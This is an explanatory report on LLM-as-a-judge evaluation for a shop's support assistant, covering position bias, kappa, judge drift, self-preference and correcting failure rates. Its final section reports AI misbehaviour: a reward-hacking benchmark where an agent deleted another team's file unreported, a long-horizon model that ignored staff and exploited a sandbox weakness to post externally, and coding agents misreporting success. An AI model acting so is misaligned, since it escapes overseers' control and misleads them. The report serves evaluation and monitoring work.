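*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, then had other models compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for 30%. A simple remedy is to run the comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times.

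The problem is worst when the answers are close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges on sets of answers that all came from one model. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these difficult cases. People also had inconsistent preferences on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

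### Twenty-one judges and 541,000 judgments

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of judges. It covers 21 models from nine providers, with about 541,000 judgments collected in 118 runs in March and April 2026. All the judges used the same pairwise instruction at temperature zero, with built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

The judges were tested on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which experts chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, mainly on subjects such as maths and programming, with labels based on correctness instead of taste. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows six of the judges, and its last two columns are from MT-Bench.

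| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Test-retest | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
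| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511, so small differences greatly affected the ranking. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored almost the same on MT-Bench but scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 respectively on JudgeBench.

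JudgeBench is the better guide for the shop, because whether a reply states the returns policy correctly is a matter of fact, not taste. Judges have improved greatly on it since 2024, when *JudgeBench* reported that a judge based on GPT-4o got only 57% right, little better than guessing. In Norman and colleagues' test, GPT-4o got 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. Price is a poor guide to quality. The open model GPT-oss 120B had a kappa of 0.687 at $0.15 per million input tokens, while GPT-4o had 0.309 at $2.50.

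Qwen 3 8B is the study's most striking case. Its test-retest reliability of 0.992 was the highest of the 17 judges tested for it, but it also had the largest position bias. Norman and colleagues measure position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating

$$\left|P(\text{first answer wins}) - 0.5\right|$$

An unbiased judge scores 0, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0.5. If there were no ties, Qwen's score of 0.192 would mean that the answer in one position won about 69% of the time. A judge can therefore repeat the same mistake very reliably, which the paper calls the "consistency-bias paradox".

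The size of the bias is hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper. Qwen's verdict changed for 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. If there are no ties, a pair with the same winner in both orders gives each position one win, so only the pairs that change can create an imbalance, and the bias could be at most about 0.095. The treatment of ties may account for the difference, but the paper does not explain it. The paradox does not depend on the exact value, because a judge that repeats itself almost perfectly should not change its verdict on nearly a fifth of MT-Bench pairs, or on 37% of JudgeBench pairs, when only the order changes.

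The study found very little length bias. The correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. However, this correlation cannot fully separate length from quality. If the longer answers happened to be slightly worse, a judge biased toward length could still show a correlation near zero.

Zheng and colleagues used a more direct test in 2023. They took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. The shop could run a similar test by padding some replies that should fail and checking that they still fail.

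### How 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

The headline finding of *Reliability without Validity* is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The paper says that a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of about 0.48, and attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one third, since there are three possible labels. But that calculation gives a much higher kappa:

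$$\frac{0.85 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.775$$

How the study handles ties probably explains the rest. Its raw agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie, but the paper mentions no such restriction for kappa, and the appendix lists ties among MT-Bench's labels. The two figures therefore seem to cover different sets of pairs.

Suppose a judge never declares a tie and agrees with people on 85% of the pairs for which they had a preference. If the two labels are equally common, chance agreement on those pairs is 50%, so kappa is 0.70. If people also rated 19% of all pairs as ties, the judge gets all of those wrong, and its overall agreement falls to 0.85 × 0.81, or about 69%. Chance agreement falls to 0.5 × 0.81, or about 40%, and kappa falls to 0.48. In this example, the final kappa is 37 points below the original 85% agreement, with 15 points due to the correction for chance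 and 22 due to ties.

Zheng and colleagues' 2023 results fit this explanation well. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of first-turn comparisons when ties were excluded, but only 66% when they were included. With chance agreement at one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, chance agreement is one half, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.956 would give a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898. Norman and colleagues do not report MT-Bench agreement with ties included, which would show whether the explanation is right.

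The finding that judges handle ties badly applies to choosing between two answers, not to pass-or-fail checks, which have no ties. The shop should still report kappa because most of its replies are good.

### Adapting the protocol to pass-or-fail grading

Norman and colleagues propose five steps before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure, alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
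2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the grading at least three times at temperature zero, without reusing stored responses.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The shop can use the first and third steps directly in its nightly check, with its own replies in place of a benchmark. The sample must include plenty of bad replies, because kappa is zero for any judge when every human label is the same. RewardBench's standard set-up has this problem because it always puts the preferred answer first, so Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order. The shop would have the same problem if it tested its judge only on replies that staff had passed. It can take bad replies from past failures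 or produce them by deliberately breaking the assistant's prompt.

For the fourth step, the shop could test the judge separately on returns, deliveries, payments and refusals, since it may grade some of these well and others poorly.

The second and fifth steps need more changes. A single reply can't be swapped with another, but Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found a related bias in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*: a judge may favour a score because of its place in the list of options. They tested six open models, rotating the options so that each score appeared equally often in each place. With five options, an unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time, but on one set of summaries Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first 12%.

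The bias persisted with two options. The most biased judge's results correspond to choosing one position about 59% of the time instead of 50%, and the least biased judge's to about 52%. Changing the order of the criteria also shifted the average score for one criterion by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. These tests involved matters of degree, such as how coherent a summary is, so the effect may well be smaller when a judge checks whether a reply promises a refund and the reply plainly does.

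Telling the judge to ignore the order in which the grades were listed made almost no difference. Averaging over different orders improved the more biased judges' agreement with people. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten orders gave, while grading ten times with the same order gave 8%. The shop could swap "pass" and "fail" in its instruction, regrade some stored replies, and see how many verdicts change.

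### Thirty-seven models and five prompts

Biskupski and Kleber's study, published in March 2026, is closer to the shop's task because in most of its tests the judge gave one of two verdicts on a single output. It covered 37 general-purpose models, five kinds of grading prompt and eight datasets with 534 entries. Six datasets tested whether a judge could recognise unwanted content, such as personal information or text that could harm a brand. The other two tested whether a judge could tell if an answer was true according to a reference, and if two statements meant the same.

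The study first dropped seven judge models that could not reliably return their verdict in the requested format. It then cut the remaining 30 models to 12 and the five prompts to three, based on trials on part of the data, running times and content filters. Finally, it tested the remaining combinations of model and prompt on all the data.

It scored the judges by *F1*, which combines precision (the share of flagged outputs that really are bad) and recall (the share of bad outputs that the judge flags):

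$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.96, with a prompt that contained detailed rules and two graded examples. Several open models with at least 32 billion parameters also did well. Most smaller models did not improve with the longer prompts. When each combination of model and prompt graded everything five times at temperature zero, agreement between runs was at least 95.5%.

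The study concludes that model judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security assessments. "Basic" matters because the tests were in English, covered single exchanges and had clear-cut verdicts. One person wrote all the labels, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed. The 0.96 is the best of 36 results and was chosen partly on the same data, which makes it slightly too high. Even at that level, a judge would be wrong on 4% of outputs, or about two verdicts a night for the shop.

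Asking the same model to review its own verdict made nearly all combinations worse. Judges trained specially for grading or filtering did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size. Some models refused to grade harmful text, and content filters blocked OpenAI's o-series models so often that the study excluded them. In the shop's refusal cases, a judge might likewise refuse to grade a reply that should raise an alarm.

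Simple instructions also did well in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND. It compared five ways of having models score open-ended answers, using expert grades for essays, biology and harmful requests. Putting the whole rubric in one prompt worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. In several cases, this method matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

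Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse in the RAND study, although Anthropic recommends grading each criterion separately. The task may explain the difference, since RAND's judges gave numerical scores to long answers, while a support reply often has to meet a few yes-or-no conditions. The shop can try both versions on the replies its staff have already graded and keep the one that agrees with the staff more often.

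## Errors a model judge can hide, and how to correct for them

Four assumptions must hold before a team can trust a judge's nightly verdicts on the usual grounds that it agreed with people on a sample of outputs. The sample must resemble the outputs the judge grades every night, its verdicts must depend on the quality the team cares about, the judge must not change after it is tested, and it must not make the same mistakes as the system it grades.

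### When almost every output is good

Suppose the shop's nightly runs produce 1,000 outputs over about the next three weeks, and 20 of them are bad. The judge fails 90% of the bad outputs (its catch rate) and 5% of the good ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge fails | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Judge passes | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

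Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are real. On a test sample of 50 good and 50 bad outputs, about 95% of the same judge's alarms would have been real, so staff who tested it that way would not expect such a high share of false alarms.

Raw agreement doesn't reveal a poor judge either, because even a poor judge scores well when most outputs are good. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, had 14 models grade feedback on 366 faulty school programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge with a 25% catch rate and a 4% false alarm rate would miss 15 of the shop's 20 bad outputs and still agree with people 94.6% of the time, almost as often as the shop's judge (94.9%).

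*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the catch rate and the share of good outputs that pass. This gives 92.5% for the shop's judge and 60.5% for the worse one, whatever the mix of good and bad outputs. The average weights the two rates equally, which may not suit a team that has to read every alarm. In one of the paper's examples, the judge with the higher balanced accuracy caught 16 more violations per 1,000 outputs than the other judge but raised 64 more false alarms.

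MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had a much worse problem with false alarms than the shop. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the company's 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 artificial test cases. Only 24 of the flags were real failures. Staff then ran most judges several times and reported a failure only if every run agreed. They also chose a judge model for each kind of failure and reworded the rubrics so that doubtful cases passed. The number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 were real failures.

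More lenient judges may miss more failures, so MagicSchool also wrote 570 cases with unmistakable failures, and the new judges caught all of them. This test is a sensible safeguard against gross errors, but it provides little evidence about subtler failures, which judges should often pass under the new rubrics. One judge had only 12 of the 570 cases, so its perfect score is compatible with a catch rate as low as 73.5%.

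A judge's error rates can also differ between kinds of output. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used one judge to look for violations such as leaked confidential information. By the paper's error counts, the judge wrongly flagged about 1% of the acceptable outputs in the Enron data, 17% in the medical data and 29% in the registrar data. This is a good reason to test the shop's judge on each topic separately.

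### Whether the judge notices a real change

A judge's verdicts can match people's for the wrong reasons. If the bad replies in the shop's sample happen to be long and apologetic, a judge that fails long, apologetic replies will look accurate.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of sentences about scientific findings. Some edits changed only the style or the order of the clauses, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim go beyond its evidence, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins or deleting the word "may". Three people independently checked every pair, and the study kept 96 of the 190 harmless edits and 246 of the 288 harmful ones.

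The study reports two numbers for each judge:

$$S = \Pr[\text{same verdict} \mid \text{harmless edit}], \qquad R = \Pr[\text{different verdict} \mid \text{harmful edit}]$$

A judge that passes everything has a perfect $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, so consistency alone doesn't show that a judge can catch harmful edits. The judges gave graded scores, and the study set each judge's pass mark so that $S$ was at least 0.9. The seven judges averaged an $S$ of 0.945 and an $R$ of 0.319, which means they missed about two thirds of the harmful edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest $R$, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

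All seven judges were better at detecting when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain. They detected 45% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21% of edits that deleted a hedge. This matters to the shop because deleting a hedge can turn "you may be able to get a refund" into "you will get a refund".

The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, and a stronger one might do better. A judge might also lower a reply's score after an edit but keep it above the pass mark, and $R$ does not count that change. But staff can easily repeat the test with 40 good replies. They can make one copy of each reply wrong with a small edit, make a harmless edit to another copy, and count how often the verdict changes.

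*A Judge Should Know What Changed* also gives a reason ordinary validation misses this weakness. On four public test sets for judges, a program that used only surface features such as length and punctuation picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 67% was for the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge can therefore reach some agreement with people on these sets without understanding the answers, though the study did not measure how much this inflates judges' scores.

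Model judges have particular difficulty with replies that claim success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish support agents that had completed a task from those that only claimed to have done so. It measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing would score 50%, and the best result across five judge models and many prompts was 64%, even though some judges received the full task specification. The judges relied on the same signs of completion that made the failures look like successes. For such claims, a database check is much better evidence than a judge's opinion.

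### A changed judge can look like drift

The shop also rents its judge from a provider, which can change it without warning. Suppose an update raises the judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 8% while the assistant stays the same. The observed failure rate rises from 6.7% to 9.6%, which looks like a serious decline in the assistant. At MagicSchool, a provider's upgrade of one judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to confirm that the product had not changed.

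Upgrading the judge model may not make it more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on a set of deliberately tricky pairs, and clearly improved it on one other dataset. None of the other 16 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a reliable difference, and no judge was best on all four datasets.

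The paper calls the resulting problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". When a score changes after a team replaces its judge, the new judge may be more accurate or biased differently, or the software may be parsing its replies differently. The study had a parsing problem itself. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points when pairs of judges debated their verdicts, but the software counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A and kept no record of them, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. The shop should therefore save the judge's full replies and record every one the software could not parse.

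The best protection is to have the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of stored, human-graded outputs, which Li calls anchors. Changing the assistant's prompt or model doesn't alter these outputs, so a lasting shift in their verdicts must come from the judge. If the suite's pass rate falls while the anchor verdicts hold steady, the assistant is the likelier cause. If the anchor verdicts shift too, the shop should have the new judge regrade last week's stored replies before comparing the two weeks.

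The set has to be fairly large. Among 200 good anchors, the rise from 5% to 8% would turn about six passes into failures. If no other verdicts changed, the chance of all six changing in that direction at random would be 1 in 64. With 50 anchors, only one or two verdicts would change, too few to distinguish from the judge's normal variation.

Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the replacement in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another when it used 200 anchors and regraded one after every five outputs. It detected the replacement in only four of 60 runs on each dataset when it used 50 anchors and regraded one after every 20 outputs.

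Too few anchors can also lead a team to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system. When Li simulated a judge that became much harsher, the smaller anchor set revealed the change so slowly that the monitor attributed it to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. Li's remedy is to wait for more anchor results before attributing a change to the system. Because the shop works in nightly batches, it can more simply regrade every anchor before anyone looks at the suite's results.

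Anchors cannot reveal every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people when the cases it grades change, for example because users start asking about something new. The human grades can also go out of date. After the shop extended its return period to 45 days, an anchor that marked it correct to refuse the return of the five-week-old kettle would have needed a new grade.

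### Mistakes the judge shares with the system

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it with criteria that software can verify, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a test. Among outputs that failed these criteria, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

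GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Yet it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, probably because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code will misunderstand it again when grading. When grading responses to simple writing instructions, most judges favoured their own only slightly, and the effect was statistically clear for just two of the twelve judges.

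Other studies disagree on how much of this is real favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each favoured its own, placing it on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies with a control group of matched outputs and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about the right verdict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no correct answer and found that self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden from the judges. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, regardless of who had made it.

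The shop should therefore leave the assistant's model name out of the grading prompt, which has no downside. That would not help when the judge and the assistant share a misunderstanding, which is enough to hide a decline. Suppose the shop moves its assistant to the same model as its judge, and the true failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. If the judge catches only 60% of its own model's mistakes, compared with 90% of the previous model's, it still catches 18 bad outputs per 1,000, and the observed failure rate stays at about 6.7%. PRISM was exposed to this risk because it used GPT-4.1 as both agent and judge.

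Choosing a judge from another company helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they came from the same developer, shared an architecture, or were individually more accurate. A team that replaces both its assistant and its judge with the best available models may therefore end up with more shared errors, even though each model makes fewer errors overall.

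### Whether a panel of judges helps

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would remove most of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for similar prompts also gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

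$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, at the same rates, the panel would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, so agreement between several judges does not prove that a verdict is correct.

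The test was hard for any panel because a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the judges' "errors" were readings that many people shared. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%, but a team doesn't know in advance which judge will be best and wouldn't have had that advantage if it had picked one of the weaker ones.

Panels are more useful against faults specific to one model. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. Adding models of a different type may not make a panel's errors much more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised decision models it tested.

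Running one judge repeatedly removes only the errors that vary between runs. If a judge's errors were independent between runs, requiring three failures in a row would cut the shop's false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01%, but also cut the catch rate from 90% to 73%. If the judge gives the same verdicts every time, neither rate changes. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated Qwen3 verdicts on the tricky pairs, and five votes raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. MagicSchool's flags were far less repeatable, which may be why its rule worked so well. A test-retest check would show how repeatable the verdicts of the shop's judge are.

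Another approach is to have one model check another's verdict and reasoning. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work and reports some gains in precision, but lists biases shared between models as an unsolved problem. Disagreement between two judges is probably most useful as a reason to ask a person.

### Correcting the failure rate

A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct for them. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $c$ the catch rate and $a$ the false alarm rate. The judge's observed failure rate $o$ is made up of the bad outputs it catches and the good outputs it wrongly flags:

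$$o = c\,\theta + a\,(1-\theta) = a + (c-a)\,\theta$$

Subtracting $a$ and dividing by $c-a$ gives the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{o-a}{c-a} = \frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05} = 0.02$$

The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and estimates the two error rates from human-graded outputs.

The formula recovers the correct 2% here, but it is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the shop believes that rate is 6% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate is 0.007/0.84, or 0.8%. At 7%, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible. An error of one point in the catch rate hardly matters, because the catch rate applies only to the 2% of outputs that are bad.

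People would have to grade about 1,800 good outputs to measure the judge's false alarm rate to within one percentage point. If they instead graded 1,800 random outputs and ignored the judge, they would know the failure rate itself to within about 0.65 points. When failures are this rare, a simple correction to the judge's results can therefore give a less accurate failure rate than the human grades alone.

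Reusing error rates from a different model is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its catch rate and false alarm rate on them were so close that the correction, which divides by the difference between the two rates, magnified every error.

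Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a method that starts with people's grades for the model in question and adjusts them only as far as the judge has proved informative:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(o_{\text{all}} - o_{\text{graded}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the failure rate from human grading, and the bracket is the judge's failure rate on the large ungraded set minus its rate on the human-graded set. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human one. On the biology questions, this method at least put Gemma ahead, but its lead of about 15 points was still far too large. That error is another reason to have people grade fresh outputs whenever the assistant moves to a new model.

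### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

In April 2026, researchers from University College London and Google DeepMind proposed a method that estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a small set of outputs with both human and judge grades, and a much larger set with only the judge's grades. For any guess at $\theta$, $c$ and $a$, software can calculate how probable the observed grades would be:

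$$\begin{aligned}\ell = {} & n_{11}\log(\theta c) + n_{10}\log(\theta(1-c)) + n_{01}\log((1-\theta)a) + n_{00}\log((1-\theta)(1-a)) \\ & + N_1\log(o) + N_0\log(1-o)\end{aligned}$$

In each $n$, the first digit of the subscript is the human grade and the second is the judge's, with 1 for bad and 0 for good, so $n_{10}$ counts the bad outputs that the judge missed. $N_1$ and $N_0$ count the outputs in the larger set that the judge failed and passed. $o$ is the failure rate predicted by the guess, $a + (c-a)\theta$. The software searches for the guess with the highest $\ell$.

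With few human grades, this search can settle on implausible error rates. The method therefore restricts $c$ and $a$ to ranges calculated from the human-graded set. Suppose people grade 200 of the shop's outputs and find four bad ones. The judge catches all four and wrongly flags 10 of the 196 good ones. At the paper's usual setting, the catch rate must lie between 66% and 97%, and the false alarm rate between about 3.7% and 7.5%. More human grades would narrow both ranges.

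Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike, roughly the same gain as collecting 10% more human grades. A version that first groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human grades were scarce. If the true error rates lie outside the ranges, the estimate is biased, and grading more outputs with the judge alone will not remove that bias. The paper also confirms that mistakes about the false alarm rate matter most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, an error of one point in that rate biases the estimate 49 times as much as an error of one point in the catch rate.

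No calculation can extract much from a judge that is mostly raising false alarms. By the paper's formula for the method without limits on the error rates, the most that unlimited extra judge grades can reduce the variance of the estimate is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(c-a)^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{o(1-o)} = \frac{0.85^2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.067 \times 0.933} \approx 0.23$$

The shop's judge would make 100 random human grades about as informative as 130 without it. Kohli cites a related proof that no correction method can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

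### Which outputs people should grade

The judge is much more useful for deciding which outputs people should read. If staff read the 67 outputs that the judge failed, they will find 18 of the 20 bad ones. In 67 random outputs they would expect to find one.

Reading only the alarms would never reveal what the judge misses, so people also need to grade a random sample of the passes. Suppose staff grade all 67 alarms and 300 of the 933 passes, and find 18 bad outputs among the alarms and one among the passes. Each sampled pass stands for about 3.1 passes, so the estimated failure rate is

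$$\frac{18 + 1 \times 933/300}{1000} \approx 2.1\%$$

The standard error of this estimate is about 0.2 percentage points. It would be about 0.6 if staff graded 367 outputs chosen at random from the whole set. The estimate needs no assumption about the judge's error rates, because staff have checked both kinds of verdict. This requires the shop's staff to grade three or four alarms and 15 passes a night. The estimate covers only the shop's own test prompts, not everything customers ask.

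Even if all 300 sampled passes are good, the judge may have missed failures among the rest. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of bad outputs among the passes, or up to nine of the 933. For serious mistakes, such as disclosing a customer's address, staff might reasonably read every output on that topic.

The people grading should not see the judge's verdict first, since it could influence theirs. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practical guide based on work with more than 30 companies, recommends that a domain expert review outputs again periodically and after any material change. At the shop, such changes would include a new returns policy or a new model for the assistant or the judge.

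Adding newly graded outputs to the anchor set keeps it in line with current policy and the suite's current questions. But each night's comparison should use only anchors that were also in the set the night before, or a change in the anchors will look like a change in the judge.

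## What a fixed set of tests can miss

After the shop fixes its weak test cases and its checks, all 50 cases might pass every night for a year. By the rule of three, 18,250 good answers in a row mean the failure rate on these questions is very probably below one in 6,000. That limit applies only to these 50 questions, and the suite becomes less informative as it ages.

### Questions nobody thought of

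A woman who received a toaster as a gift asks the shop's AI assistant for a refund. The assistant finds the order and tells her who bought the toaster and what he paid. In all 20 of the shop's test cases on returns, the customer is also the buyer, so the nightly run will never reveal this fault.

Such gaps are likely even in a well-made suite. If the assistant mishandles a kind of question that makes up 1% of the total, and the 50 test cases were a random sample of real questions, the chance that none of them is of that kind would be

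$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

In practice, test writers include the cases they can think of, so their tests cover foreseeable problems better than a random sample would, but unforeseen problems worse.

The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests in early December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. The cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

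Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each of 20 models by averaging its cheating rate across 25 scenarios. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. Adding one scenario in which Astra always cheated would raise its score from 0.8% to 4.6%. Adding ten in which Gemini 3.8 Flash never cheated would lower its score only to 45%. The test can therefore separate the best models from the worst, but a difference of a few points may depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote.

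Another suite can also give different results for the same models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, reports rates of about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus on a benchmark still in development. Both results may be right, since the two suites put the models in different situations. The test set-up matters too. METR (2026), which evaluates new models, believes the prompts in the software around a model can influence how often it cheats.

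A company choosing a model for its own agent can reasonably use Gray Swan's results to rule out the worst candidates. The results don't measure how often the model will cheat on the agent's tasks, because the 25 scenarios did not come from those tasks.

### Adding cases from real use

The usual way to fill gaps is to turn failures in real use into test cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such failure, by a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of one task only to Slack, an internal chat service. The public project's instructions were to post results on the website GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access, then posted the results.

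Earlier models had stopped at the same obstacle, so tests based on their behaviour were unlikely to cover what a model might do after an hour of trying. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in use. The company concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and it now combines testing with monitoring and the ability to pause a model.

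Past incidents only include failures somebody noticed, and users often can't notice when an agent wrongly reports success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. At a rate of 2%, a reviewer who reads 150 random sessions has a 95% chance of finding at least one such case, whether or not any user complained.

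A team can also test a new model on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off recent ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. A model judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared this method with a suite of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparisons. The suite of prompts did so in seven of 13, which is close to chance.

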